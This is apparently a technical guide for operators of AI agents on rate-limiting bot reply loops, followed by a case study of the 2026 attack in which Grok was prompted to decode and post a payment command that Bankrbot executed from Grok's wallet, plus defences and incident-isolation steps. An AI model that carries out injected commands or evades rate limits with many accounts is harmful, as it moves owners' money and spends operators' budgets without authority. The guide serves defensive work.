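The gateway can count messages and turns beforehand, so it can refuse the next one before spending anything. Limits on tokens or money track the cost more closely, but the gateway can total these only while the model works or afterwards, so the last turn may exceed the limit.

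The operator also has to decide whose messages share a count:

- A limit for each sender stops one noisy account, but an owner with ten accounts gets ten times the limit.
- A limit for each pair covers what two accounts send each other. The agent can go on working with other partners, but in a channel with nine other bots, a limit of 20 messages a minute per pair could let through 180 a minute.
- A limit for each thread catches a long exchange whoever takes part. A bot that opens a new thread for every message never reaches it.
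- A limit for the whole account covers every exchange, but once it runs out the agent stops answering people too. A stranger could use it up on purpose.

Some common limits don't cover reply loops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of endless loops in agent software, argues that a loop becomes a problem when no effective limit covers its feedback path, the route by which one step leads to the next. LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, have settings (`max_iterations` and `max_turns`) that cap the steps within a single run. In a reply loop, the feedback path goes through the other company's bot, and each message from that bot starts a new run with the counter back at zero.

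### OpenClaw's pair guard

If a limit of 20 messages a minute resets at the start of each clock minute, a bot can send 20 messages at the end of one minute and 20 at the start of the next, for a total of 40 within a few seconds. A sliding window prevents this by counting the messages in the 60 seconds before each new one. After a bot exceeds the limit, the software can impose a cooldown, a period during which it drops the bot's further messages.

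OpenClaw's loop protection uses both. By default, OpenClaw allows a pair of bots 20 events in 60 seconds and then imposes a 60-second cooldown. When a bot's message arrives, the guard works roughly as follows:

1. If the pair is in a cooldown, drop the message.
2. Otherwise, delete the pair's events that are more than 60 seconds old and add the new one.
3. If the list now has more than 20 events, drop the message and start a cooldown.
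4. If it has 20 or fewer, let the message start a turn.

Messages in both directions count towards the same total. If events arrive every d seconds, the twenty-first comes 20d seconds after the first, and both fall within the window only if

20d < 60, or d < 3.

Replies every 2 seconds therefore trip the guard after 40 seconds, but replies every 4 seconds never trip it, even though they add up to 21,600 a day. Many models need more than 3 seconds to write a reply, especially if they call a tool first, so the default settings will catch simple scripts and fast models but miss many loops between AI agents.

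OpenClaw's documentation used to say that the guard stops two bots from "replying to each other indefinitely". According to the current version, the guard limits only rapid exchanges, and slower ones can continue.

The guard also limits bursts more than totals. Suppose a bot posts every 2 seconds whether or not anyone answers. It gets 20 messages through in 40 seconds, is blocked for the 60-second cooldown and then starts again, so about 17,000 messages get through a day. If it posted every 4 seconds instead, all 21,600 of its daily messages would get through.

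#### When only one side runs OpenClaw

The 40-second figure assumes that one gateway counts both agents' messages. OpenClaw's *Plugin runtime config and utilities*, a developer page, describes the guard as covering "bot-authored inbound messages". The agent's own replies are outbound, so if only the operator runs OpenClaw, probably only the other bot's messages count. If the two take turns sending a message every 2 seconds, the other bot's messages arrive 4 seconds apart and never trip the guard. That exchange would total 43,200 messages a day, and the operator would pay for half of them.

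The same probably applies if both companies run OpenClaw, because each gateway keeps its count in its own memory. Even an operator with two agents on one gateway shouldn't rely on the 40 seconds without a test, since OpenClaw keeps separate counts for separate accounts. An operator can test this by letting the agent and a second bot answer each other quickly and seeing when the agent stops. On Telegram, OpenClaw also logs each turn it drops.

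Several other details affect the count:

- The guard ignores messages from people, so an agent that uses an ordinary user account never trips it.
- On Discord and Slack, each channel has its own count, so a pair that moves to another channel starts again from zero. On Telegram, one count covers all the topics of a forum chat.
- If a platform delivers the same event twice within the window, OpenClaw can recognise its ID and count it once.
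- Restarting the gateway clears the counts.

The operator can lower the limit for a platform, an account or, on some platforms, a single channel. OpenClaw's examples use a limit of 8 events a minute, which catches events less than 7.5 seconds apart, and a limit of 5 a minute, which catches events less than 12 seconds apart.

### Why one dropped message can end a loop

In a strict back-and-forth, each message is a reply to the one before. Once the gateway drops a message from the courier's bot, the agent doesn't reply, so the bot has nothing to answer and the exchange ends, however long the cooldown is. The cooldown's length matters when the bot sends several messages at once, because the agent might answer one that arrives just after the dropped one.

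The loop starts again if anything else produces a message. Many programs repeat a request that gets no answer, which can restart the loop. A scheduled job can also restart it, like the one Flux created to check for new messages from Ash. If a timer restarts a fast loop every ten minutes and the guard lets 20 events through each time, the two agents still exchange 2,880 messages a day.

A third agent can restart the loop by commenting on the last message, which gives both agents something new to answer. It also forms a new pair with each of them, and the guard allows each new pair 20 events.

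The gateway shouldn't announce in the channel that it has dropped a message, because the other bot may answer the announcement.

### Catching slow loops

A longer window catches slower exchanges. For example, the operator could change OpenClaw's guard on Discord to allow 40 events an hour:

```json5
{
  channels: {
    discord: {
      botLoopProtection: {
        maxEventsPerWindow: 40,
        windowSeconds: 3600,
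        cooldownSeconds: 3600,
      },
    },
  },
}
```

This stops a bot that keeps sending messages less than 90 seconds apart for an hour. The guard has only one window per pair, so the operator loses the one-minute limit, and a fast loop can run for 40 events instead of 20. If the limit is too low, the longer cooldown also shuts out a useful partner for an hour.

A daily budget limits the total number of messages, however they are spaced. The count is better kept in a file or database than in the gateway's memory, so that a restart doesn't reset it. A daily budget won't stop two agents that answer each other once every half hour, because each takes only 48 turns a day, but such an exchange also costs little to run.

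#### Maximum depth

A depth limit works no matter how quickly or slowly the messages arrive. The software counts how many replies separate a message from the one that started the exchange, and stops answering beyond a set number. On platforms where messages don't record what they reply to, it can count the bot messages since a person last wrote. An agent on an ordinary user account would keep resetting that count, because its messages would be treated as a person's.

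If every agent in a channel applies a depth limit D and each message draws m replies on average, the expected length of an exchange is

1 + m + m² + … + m^D.

For two agents that always answer, m is 1, and a depth limit of 6 ends the exchange after 7 messages. For the ten agents in the earlier example, m is 2.7, and even a depth limit of 4 allows about 84 messages. A crowded channel therefore also needs a limit on the total number of messages. If only the operator's agent applies the depth limit, that agent stops taking part but the others continue.

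#### Agents that answer as a group

OpenClaw has a separate limit for groups of an operator's own agents that answer the same incoming message. It allows four rounds, including the first, and 32 turns in total. Eight agents can complete all four rounds, but ten would reach the turn limit two turns into the fourth. The group also stops if every agent passes.

According to OpenClaw's *broadcast groups*, runs that fail or produce no answer count toward the turn limit. The limit does not cap the number of messages, since one turn can send several. The next incoming message gets a new turn budget, so the operator also needs the pair guard if another company's bot keeps writing to the group.

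#### Removing duplicates

Software can remove duplicates by comparing message IDs or text. Comparing IDs stops an agent from answering the same item twice. On Moltbook, some posts stayed at the top of the feed for weeks and collected between 43,000 and 113,000 comments. Zenity Labs attributes this partly to agents that found the same posts at every heartbeat and commented again. A saved list of the posts each agent had already answered, identified by ID, would have prevented the repeat comments.

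Comparing the text of messages works for detecting spam and templates. Li cites an analysis in which about a third of Moltbook's messages were copies of popular templates. Text comparison works less well on a loop between two language models, because they can thank each other in different words every time.

Telegram recommends combining these measures for bots that write to each other. It advises developers to remove repeated messages, limit the rate for each chat and each bot, and set a maximum depth and a timeout both overall and for each pair. Developers choose the numbers, but a bot has to remain stable when another one replies "immediately and repeatedly".

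### Moltbook's limits and whether they held

Moltbook published its limits in its instruction files. *Form Without Function* reconstructed the changes from archived copies, and other researchers ran into limits while using the forum. For example, *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports a cap on requests to the forum's API.

| What Moltbook limited | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, from 31 January | 100 a day, at least 20 seconds apart | *Form Without Function* |
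| New agents' first 24 hours, from 8 February | 3 posts, 20 comments, 1 new community | *Form Without Function* |
| Posts | One every 2 hours on the first day, then one every 30 minutes | Zenity Labs |
| Requests | About 100 a minute | *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* |
| Repeated posts or comments | Suspension for 24 hours, then for a week | Zenity Labs |

The two sets of limits for new agents don't match, because one post every two hours would allow 12 on the first day. Moltbook may have changed the rule or applied both.

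The comment limit failed at least once. Li found that four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, nearly a third of the sample's comments. Of those, 118,199 were from 5 February, five days after the limit appeared, and they made up almost all of the comments with a readable timestamp. Four accounts that kept to the limit could have written 400 that day. When several of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, and Li concludes that one person ran all four.

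One explanation is that the limit was in the instruction file but the server did not enforce it. An agent that reads the file may comply, but a script can post directly without reading it. Li describes the forum at that time as having no rate limits to stop an operator from posting thousands of times a minute.

Individual agents provide weaker evidence. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an agent, eudaemon_0, that joined on 29 January and wrote 6,224 comments over eleven days, 48 per cent of them less than five seconds after the previous one. Its fastest comments date from 30 January, before the limit, but to stay within the limit afterwards, it would have had to write more than 5,300 comments in its first two days. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found an account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, when one post every half hour would have allowed 720.

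*Form Without Function* concludes that hard limits work and that agents ignore advice. Its main evidence is that new agents' average number of first-day actions fell by 88 per cent, from 32.9 to 4.0, after the caps of 8 February. The caps probably don't explain most of this fall. The average number of posts hardly changed, from 3.8 to 3.6, and stayed above the supposed maximum of 3. Other actions fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4, far below the 20 comments that the rule still allowed. The earlier period also included the days when commenting on the forum peaked, so any later week would look quiet. The study found no visible effect from the comment limit of 31 January.

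#### Many accounts under one operator

The post limits slowed Zenity Labs' link experiment, so the researchers used several accounts, each within its own limit. Judging by the upvotes they gave one of their own posts, they had at least 14 accounts, enough to publish 672 posts a day.

It is unclear how common this was. *Form Without Function* found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, only eight of which had more than one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. Wiz's average of 88 agents per owner seems to contradict this, but it dates from the forum's first days and doesn't count X accounts, and one person can have many X accounts. Of the linked accounts, 71 per cent had a default picture and no description, which could mean that people opened one just for their agent or that they opened dozens.

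A platform can make it harder to evade rate limits with multiple accounts by counting requests from something the accounts share, such as an IP address. Bluesky's rate limits include 3,000 requests per IP address in five minutes, so accounts on one machine use up the same allowance. Someone with access to many addresses can still get around this limit.

An operator shouldn't count on Moltbook to keep the number of posts from other agents manageable, but the operator can limit how many posts their own agent reads at each visit. The forum's limits also apply to the operator's agent. If it visits every half hour and keeps to 100 comments a day, it can write only about two per visit.

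### Choosing the numbers

Bluesky set its limits on account activity to constrain spam bots without affecting any human users. An account gets 5,000 points an hour and 35,000 a day, and creating something, such as a post or a like, uses 3. At the full hourly rate, an account would use up its daily points in seven hours. An agent could still reply every 7.4 seconds all day, far more often than most operators could afford.

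An operator can apply the same principle to the agent's own traffic:

1. Collect at least two weeks of logs, including a busy period, and remove any loops.
2. For each partner, find the busiest hour, the busiest day and the longest useful exchange without a person.
3. Set each limit at about twice that figure.
4. Multiply the daily limits by the cost of a turn. If the result is more than the operator can afford to lose in a day, lower the limits or use a cheaper model.
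5. Set a limit for the whole account that leaves enough for people when every bot has reached its own limit.
6. For a week, record what the limits would have dropped without dropping anything. Then switch them on.

Doubling is a rule of thumb. A partner whose traffic varies a lot needs a higher limit, and an agent that can take expensive actions needs a lower one.

Suppose the logs show the following, with an average cost of 2 cents a turn:

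| What the limit covers | Busiest normal period | Limit | Highest daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier's bot, per hour | 20 turns | 40 turns | |
| Courier's bot, per day | 100 turns | 200 turns | $4.00 |
| Warehouse's bot, per day | 40 turns | 80 turns | $1.60 |
| Messages in a row without a person | 6 | 12 | |
| Whole account, per day | $4.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

If both bots use up their limits, they cost $5.60, and the remaining $4.40 pays for 220 turns with people, compared with 80 on the busiest day. The limit for the whole account is in dollars because turns cost more as a thread grows.

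Suppose the courier's bot and the agent get into a loop, with a message sent every 4 seconds. The limit on messages in a row stops the loop after 12 messages, which takes less than a minute and costs 12 cents. If the bot opens a new thread each time and the software doesn't keep count across threads, the hourly limit stops the loop after 40 turns, which takes just over five minutes and costs 80 cents. If something restarts the loop every hour, it reaches the daily limit in the fifth hour, at $4. Without any limits, the loop would cost $216 a day, and more as the threads grew.

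However, once the loop has used up the daily limit of 200 turns, the agent can't answer real questions about parcels until the next day. An alert at 100 turns would give the operator time to find the cause, and the operator can raise the limit on a busy day.

A limit is too tight if it mostly takes effect when business is good. Other signs are that partners repeat a question after a cooldown, or that the limit drops messages the operator would have wanted the agent to answer. The operator should read a sample of dropped messages every week at first, because a courier's bot probably won't complain about being ignored, as a person might.

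A limit that never takes effect may be too loose. It is too loose if the operator learns about loops from the bill, or if the logs show long exchanges between bots that ended for reasons other than the limit. The operator can test the limit by starting a loop with a test bot, once at full speed and once with a reply every ten seconds. The test is worth repeating when the agent gets a new model, since a faster model can make a slow loop fast and a more expensive one uses up the same budget in fewer turns.

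## Limiting what another agent's message can do: the Bankr and Grok case

Any workable rate limit lets at least one message through, and how much that message can harm the operator depends on what actions the agent can take. In the clearest example so far, one agent on X had blocked another, but its developers accidentally removed the block.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers X users who mention it. Bankrbot is the X account of Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency commands written in plain English. If a user mentions Bankrbot in a post and tells it to send money to a friend, it makes the payment from the user's wallet, an account for holding cryptocurrency. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with it. Units of a cryptocurrency are called tokens, which are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads.

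### The first block, March 2025

On 7 March 2025, an X user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new cryptocurrency. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot (DRB), and Bankrbot treated the public reply as a command and created the token. Other users then got Grok to launch 16 more, according to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025).

Bankr required an account to hold 5 million of Bankr's own tokens to launch a cryptocurrency, which might have prevented this because Grok's wallet held too few. But someone from Bankr's community sent the wallet the tokens it needed. A stranger could therefore give Grok a permission that nobody at xAI had requested.

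Grok's wallet received a share of the fees from DRB trades. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that the total exceeded $500,000 within about a week.

Published accounts conflict on whether anyone took money from the wallet that month. Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, reports that later on 7 March a user manipulated Grok into handing over fees worth about 4 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum network. The OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions*, an entry in an AI incident database, classes the episode as a hazard that caused no harm.

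Peaster's account is more convincing than the OECD entry. It quotes the announcement in which Bankr's pseudonymous co-founder, Deployer, cut Grok off "to safeguard Grok's future clanker fees" (Clanker is the tool that created the tokens). The word "future" suggests that some earlier fees had already been lost. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary of news articles, so its judgement depends on what those articles mentioned. It also states that Grok created its own wallet, but Bankr created it.

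Deployer told The Block that Grok was not built to manage a wallet responsibly. Blocking Grok kept Bankrbot from responding to it, but the money stayed in the wallet and more fees arrived. Peaster reports that the wallet took in more than $600,000 between the block and mid-March. By then, more money depended on this one rule, and nobody had added another limit to protect it.

### The transfer of May 2026

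On 4 May 2026, an attacker got Grok to decode a disguised message and post the result, which was a payment command addressed to Bankrbot. Bankrbot then sent 3 billion DRB from Grok's wallet to the attacker.

Estimates of the value range from about $150,000 to just over $200,000. *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026) gives $150,000 to $174,000, and CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives $155,000 to $200,000. The estimates probably differ because the sources used different prices for DRB, since its price moved when the attacker sold.

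The highest figure, $204,000, comes from a security report by MetaMask, a wallet company. Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi and Crypto Ecosystem Faces Considerable Threats from Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* (2026), which summarises that report, calls the transfer the first documented case of a prompt injection draining a live wallet. If Peaster is right about the 4 ETH, the same wallet had lost money in a similar way 14 months earlier.

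Deployer said, according to CryptoSlate, that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had a hardcoded block on Grok to stop one language model from passing a prompt injection to another. The developers did not carry the block over when they rewrote the agent. After the transfer, they added what Deployer called a stronger block on Grok's account.

Bankr's developers knew about the danger before the transfer. Their *Twitter Agent Skill*, a guide for people who run their own agents on X, was available by 30 April, four days earlier. Under its rules, those agents must never mention Bankrbot unless a person has approved that particular post. They must also wait for approval if a draft contains a wallet address, or the word "send" with the name of a currency. These rules would have kept the payment command off X if Grok had followed them, but Grok belongs to another company and Bankr could not make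 it follow them.

#### How much came back

Deployer said that 80 per cent of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. CryptoSlate also mentions reports that the attacker kept some of the funds as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says only that linked funds were "returned or converted".

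Deployer's figure is the best available, but the final loss is still uncertain. If the transfer was worth $150,000 to $200,000, the missing fifth was worth $30,000 to $40,000. The recovery also depended a lot on luck. According to Rivera Campos, the money came back only after the DRB community identified the attacker.

#### What the membership token did

Several accounts say that a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a unique digital certificate in Grok's wallet, played a role in the attack. Rivera Campos writes that the attacker sent it there and that it let the wallet bypass the usual transfer limits. CryptoSlate more cautiously reports that the NFT was in the wallet before the attack and widened the wallet's privileges, but does not treat this as the whole explanation.

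Bankr's documentation suggests that the NFT had a narrower role. Bankr's *Safety & Access Control* guidance, which predates the transfer, describes no cap on transfers that an NFT could have lifted. However, according to a copy of Bankr's documentation from about June 2026, Bankrbot silently ignores X users who are not members of Bankr Club. The NFT may therefore have allowed Grok to get an answer from Bankrbot without changing how much Grok could send.

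Even that is uncertain. The June documentation also describes the original NFTs as collectibles that do not grant membership, but it was written after the transfer. In March 2025, Peaster described the planned club as a membership programme based on 1,000 NFTs. Bankr could have ended the connection between the NFTs and membership before or after the attack.

If the block had still been in place, Bankrbot would have ignored Grok whether or not Grok counted as a member. If the NFT did give Grok the access it needed, a stranger had once again met a requirement for Grok by sending something to its wallet.

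### Why one missing rule was enough

Bankrbot correctly identified the account that posted the payment command. According to Deployer, each wallet belongs to whoever controls the matching X account, and the command came from Grok's account.

For most users, this is a reasonable way to decide whether to pay, because someone who posts a payment command from their own account probably wants the payment. This isn't true of Grok, because any X user can influence what it posts by asking it a question. Nobody with authority over the wallet had decided to send the money. Better account verification would not have prevented the payment, because the post did come from Grok's account.

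In its principles for AI products that handle money, Consumer Reports asks developers to authenticate messages between agents and to test whether those messages can give an agent more authority than it should have. Bankrbot would have failed this test even though it would have passed the authentication check.

The block had covered this weakness by refusing everything from Grok. Without it, nothing else stopped a public post from triggering the payment. There was no effective list of approved recipients or cap on the amount, and nobody had to confirm the transfer.

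A second barrier helps most if it can't fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose a block is missing or broken 5 per cent of the time, and so is a spending cap. If the two fail independently, an attacker finds both down only

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or 0.25 per cent of the time. If both are in the agent's code and a rewrite removes them together, the figure is still 5 per cent. The cap should therefore be in a separate system, such as the wallet service or the company's bank. An instruction to the model is not a separate barrier either, since the message that fools the model may also persuade it to ignore the instruction.

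### Limits that hold when a block fails

By mid-May, Bankr's documentation described controls at two levels. Some apply to a whole wallet, whether the command comes from X, Telegram, the website or a program. Bankr enforces these when it submits a transaction to the cryptocurrency network. Other controls apply only to one API key, a secret code that lets a program use Bankr. A transaction made with a key has to pass both sets of controls.

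Because the older guidance described only controls on keys, the mid-May version may describe a response to the attack, although Bankr does not say so.

| Limit | Would it have stopped this transfer? | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Yes, if it covered commands from X | Reading and repeating private information |
| Approved recipients | Yes, unless the attacker's address was on the list | Unwanted payments to approved recipients |
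| Spending caps | Yes, at Bankr's current default | Smaller thefts |
| Human confirmation | Yes, if the request went to a person outside X | Payments that the person approves by mistake |
| No execution from X replies | Yes | Commands that arrive by other routes |

#### Read-only mode

In read-only mode, the software removes every tool that can change something. On Bankr, an agent can still look up prices and balances but can't trade or send money, even if an attacker's message completely fools the model.

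Bankr's version applies to API keys, so it would not have stopped this transfer, because the command came in a public reply on X. Deployer later recommended also limiting what a key can do and which internet addresses can use it, but those controls would not have stopped the transfer either.

Bankr's older guidance lists read-only mode as off by default, while the mid-May documentation lists it as on for new keys. This is a sensible change, since an operator will soon notice if an agent can't spend money when it needs to, but may not notice that it has spending access it doesn't need until someone takes advantage of it.

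#### Approved recipients

If a wallet can send money only to listed addresses, an attacker has to get an address onto the list first. On Bankr, a new address becomes usable only after a waiting period, 24 hours by default and at most a week. Removing an address and adding it again restarts the wait. The owner has to make these changes on the website and can't make them with an API key.

This would have stopped the transfer whatever its size. It suits an agent that pays the same few suppliers, but not one that pays new people every day. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists the feature as off by default, so an operator has to turn it on.

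Other companies protect their lists in similar ways. Circle, which also provides wallets for agents, emails the owner a code to confirm each new rule. An operator should check that the agent can't read that inbox, because an agent that handles the operator's email could find the code there.

#### Spending caps

Bankr's wallets now have default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. The transfer from Grok's wallet was at least 300 times either limit.

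The daily cap matters more. Members of Bankr Club can send 1,000 messages a day. With only a cap on each transaction, an attacker who sent one payment command per message could take up to

1,000 × $500 = $500,000

in a day, more than twice the value of the May transfer. With the daily cap as well, taking $150,000 would need 300 days. The attacker could still take $500 on the first day, so the operator has to choose a cap that reflects what a day's theft may cost.

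To enforce a cap in dollars, Bankr needs to know what each token is worth. If a cap is on and Bankr can't find a token's price, it rejects the transaction. Otherwise an attacker could get around the cap by choosing a token with no available price.

Bankr suggests daily limits of $500 to $5,000 for a trading agent that runs on a server and $100 for testing. It also advises operators to give an agent its own wallet and add small amounts as needed, which limits the loss to the wallet's balance even if every cap fails. Grok's wallet instead kept accumulating trading fees that nobody planned to spend.

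#### Human confirmation

The person who confirms a payment has to receive the request through a channel that the attacker can't influence. If Bankrbot had asked Grok on X to confirm the payment, the attacker could have tried to get Grok to do so.

MetaMask's wallet for agents handles this better. It holds a payment for the owner to approve in a phone app or by email when either the owner's policy requires approval or an automatic scan flags the transaction. There is no sign that anyone at xAI was looking after Grok's wallet, so a request for approval might have gone unanswered, in which case the money would have stayed there.

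Confirmation takes time, and people who approve dozens of routine payments a day stop reading them carefully. A threshold helps by letting small payments through, up to a daily cap, so that a person only has to approve unusual ones.

The threshold also has to be stored somewhere the agent can't change it, such as the wallet's own settings. According to Bankr's June documentation, users can tell the agent "never confirm trades under $50", and the agent saves this preference to a memory file that it reads at every turn. Because the agent can write to this file, a false preference could get into it, and the agent might then stop asking about much larger payments.

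#### Switching off execution from public replies

Deployer also pointed to a per-account setting that stops Bankr from carrying out commands in X replies. The setting would have stopped the transfer, and CryptoSlate describes it as already available at the time.

For many operators, this is the best limit to start with. It causes little inconvenience if the owner normally gives commands on the website or in a private chat, and it works against every account on X, including agents the operator has never heard of. But it leaves other routes open, because Bankr's agent also answers on Telegram, on the website and through a command-line program, with the same memory and files.

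#### Limits that nobody turns on

Grok's wallet shows why optional security settings are weak protection. Only someone who could sign in with Grok's X account could have changed them, and xAI had little reason to look after a wallet that another company had created. A service that opens accounts automatically should therefore choose defaults that are safe for an owner who never signs in.

Ripple's wallet service has such a default. Every new wallet can receive money but can't send any until someone creates a policy that allows it. Under this rule, Grok's wallet could have collected fees for 14 months without an attacker being able to take them. Bankr's $500 caps are looser, but they also protect a wallet whose owner does nothing.

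### The same limits on an agent without a wallet

Most agents don't hold cryptocurrency, but many can do something that is hard to undo. Suppose the operator's agent on Discord can look up orders, email customers and issue refunds. The operator could set the following limits:

- When another company's bot starts the turn, the agent gets only the tool for looking up orders.
- Refunds can go only to the card that paid for the order.
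- A refund can't exceed $50, and all refunds in a day can't exceed $500.
- Larger refunds wait until the operator approves them on a phone.
- The email tool can send an order's details only to the address on that order.

The shop's payment provider or a small separate program should enforce these rules. OpenClaw can already enforce the first one, except when the agent reads a bot's text while working for the operator. The other four apply no matter who started the turn.

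The agent must also be unable to bypass the separate program. If the agent can run any command on the operator's machine and the payment provider's secret key is stored there, it could use the key to issue a refund directly. The program should therefore run under another account or on another machine, and only the program should hold the key.

These limits also make it easier to decide which bots to admit. In the earlier example, admitting unknown bots was worthwhile only if an incident cost less than about $2,700. With refunds capped at $500 a day, an operator who notices a problem within five days loses at most $2,500 in refunds. That is below the threshold, but it doesn't include the cost of any leaked customer data.

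### Keeping a block in place

Bankr's developers had the right rule in March 2025 but lost it through ordinary maintenance. An operator can guard against this with a few routines that take little time once set up.

#### Keep the block in configuration

A rule buried in an agent's code is easy to leave out of a rewrite, especially if the person doing the rewrite doesn't know why it is there. A configuration file is separate from the code and can record the reason:

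```json
{
  "blockedAccounts": [
    {
      "platform": "x",
      "id": "GROK_ID",
      "reason": "Strangers can make it post payment commands",
      "added": "2025-03"
    },
    {
      "platform": "x",
      "id": "TEST_ID",
      "reason": "Our own account, used to test this list",
      "added": "2025-03"
    }
  ]
}
```

The new code still has to read the file. The program that starts the agent should refuse to start it if the list is missing or empty. If the developers had kept their block this way and forgotten it in the rewrite, they could still have lost it, but a test would have given them a second chance to notice.

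#### Test it after every change

The operator should run the test after any change to the software, the model, the configuration or the agent's tools. It needs two accounts that the operator controls, one on the blocklist and one that the agent admits:

1. From the blocked account, send a command with a small but visible effect, such as a payment of one cent.
2. Check that no turn started, no money moved and the log recorded a refusal.
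3. Send the same command from the admitted account and check that the payment goes through. If it doesn't, the agent may have ignored the blocked account only because it was offline.
4. Repeat the first two steps for every way of reaching the agent, including replies, mentions, quotes and private messages.
5. On a test copy of the agent, remove the block and try a payment above the cap, then one to an unlisted address. The wallet should refuse both.

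The last step on Bankr requires an address that belongs to somebody else, because Bankr always allows transfers to the owner's own addresses. The operator can't post from Grok's account, but can check Grok's entry on the list by feeding the test copy a saved message with Grok's account ID.

A failed test should stop the release automatically. Developers also have to store the test separately from the agent's code, because a rewrite that removes the block could remove its test too. Rivera Campos recommends testing repeatedly as the code changes. Her company, Giskard, sells such tests, but the Bankr case supports her advice. A test written along with the first block would have failed the first time anyone ran it on the rewritten agent.

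#### Log refusals

A log of blocked messages lets the operator tell a working block from a day when there was nothing to block, since the two otherwise look much alike. Each entry should give the time, the account ID, the route and the rule that blocked the message. The agent should not be able to read the log if it includes the message's text, because that text may contain the injection that was blocked.

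A sudden lack of refusals can mean that the block has gone. If a blocked account normally causes λ refusals a day at random times, the chance of seeing none for t days is

e^(−λt).

This falls to about 5 per cent when λt = 3. At six refusals a day, half a day without one after an update is a good reason to run the test again. At one refusal every two days, it would take six days without one, so the log can't replace the test for an account that rarely writes. Messages also tend to come in bursts, which makes long gaps more common than the formula implies.

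The operator should also log payments that the wallet refuses. If a cap stops a payment that a blocked account requested, the block has failed, and the operator should fix it before the attacker tries a smaller amount.

#### Review new permissions

A new feature can create new ways for another agent's message to cause harm. The documentation changes that describe Bankr's spending caps also describe a new command that lets the agent buy language model credits. The agent can spend up to $1,000 per purchase and can exchange other tokens to pay for it. The money would go to Bankr, so an attacker would gain little but could still waste the owner's funds.

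Bankr says the $500 caps apply to every outgoing transaction, so they should cover these purchases. An operator should check this, for example by lowering the cap to $1, the smallest value Bankr accepts, and trying to buy $5 of credits.

The same kind of check is worth making whenever an agent gets a new tool, chat service or scheduled task, or a higher membership level. The operator should trace each new route to the tools that can spend money, send messages or delete files, and note which limits apply to it. A route that skips the admission rule can still be acceptable if the wallet's own limits apply.

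The operator should also ask who can grant permissions. If an account gains permissions by holding an asset, as Grok's did with Bankr's tokens, anyone who can send it that asset can grant them. It is safer to give the account no new permissions until its owner signs in and accepts them.

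## Isolating an agent during an incident

Suppose the courier's bot writes to the operator's agent on Discord, and within ten minutes the agent has posted an unfamiliar link to the warehouse's bot and two customers. Caps and approved recipients may keep the losses small, but the operator still has to stop the interference. A workable order is:

1. Find out whether the agent is only receiving something harmful or also passing it on.
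2. Cut its incoming messages, its outgoing messages or both.
3. Stop its timers, background jobs and queued messages.
4. Revoke its credentials.
5. Copy its memory and logs, then clean or restore the memory.
6. Give its access back in stages.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents that use tools, has a similar checklist for containment: revoke credentials, block outgoing traffic, freeze queues and take a snapshot of the sandbox. Researchers have paid much less attention to recovery. A literature review from November 2026, *Agents of Chaos: A Systematization of Knowledge* (not the Discord study with a similar title), counted 452 safeguards, of which only 2 were for recovery.

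### Victim or source

In this example, the courier's bot misled the operator's agent, which then misled others. In the log, the link should appear in an incoming message before it appears in the agent's own posts. If it appears only in the agent's posts, the operator should look for its source in the agent's memory, its tool results and the feeds it reads.

*PropGuard* (2026), a defence for groups of agents, uses a language model to diagnose whether a problem comes from an agent itself or from the messages it receives. The model compares the agent's memory with its original task to find text that somebody may have inserted. It traces the problem to the agent if the agent pushes answers on others without evidence, and to the incoming messages if the agent has adopted a neighbour's position. An agent does not count as compromised just because it expresses uncertainty or discusses several views.

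*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that containment is difficult without diagnosis. But diagnosis takes time, and the operator can undo a hold on messages in seconds. If the agent is already sending something harmful, it makes sense to hold its messages first and read the log afterwards. If the only sign is a busy channel, the operator should first check what is starting the turns. That check would have spared Flux, a harmless agent.

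### Which messages to cut

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) describes several isolation states that an owner can put an agent into. The system is a design proposal that Yang has not built or tested. The four most useful states for an operator are below, with the situations they seem to suit.

| State | When it fits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
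| Receive-only | The agent may be spreading something, and the operator wants to see what still arrives | New messages can still change its memory or lead it to use its tools |
| Send-only | A healthy agent is being flooded but still has to send something, such as outage alerts | If the agent is infected after all, it keeps spreading the problem |
| Allowlist | One or two partners can't do without the agent, or it is returning after a clean-up | A listed partner may be the source |
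| Fully isolated | The agent has followed a hostile instruction, or nobody knows what state it is in | It can still work locally and use its tools |

Full isolation fits the example. In Yang's design, a fully isolated agent can still talk to its owner. This helps with the diagnosis, though the agent's account of what happened may be wrong.

Yang enforces these states in the network's rules and in the message broker, the program that carries messages between agents. Telling the agent to stop writing would not be enough, as Ash's failed attempts to go quiet showed. On Discord, the operator can make an agent receive-only by removing its permission to post. If the operator sets OpenClaw to refuse other bots, the change takes effect only from the next turn, so an operator who can't wait has to stop the gateway.

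The operator can't isolate the courier's bot from anyone else. The best available step is to refuse its messages and phone the courier, the warehouse and the two customers.

### Timers, jobs and credentials

Cutting off messages doesn't stop turns that a timer starts, so the operator should also switch off the heartbeat and scheduled tasks. The operator should then check the machine for programs the agent has started, since these may keep running after the gateway stops, and deal with any queued messages, which will otherwise go out when the agent reconnects.

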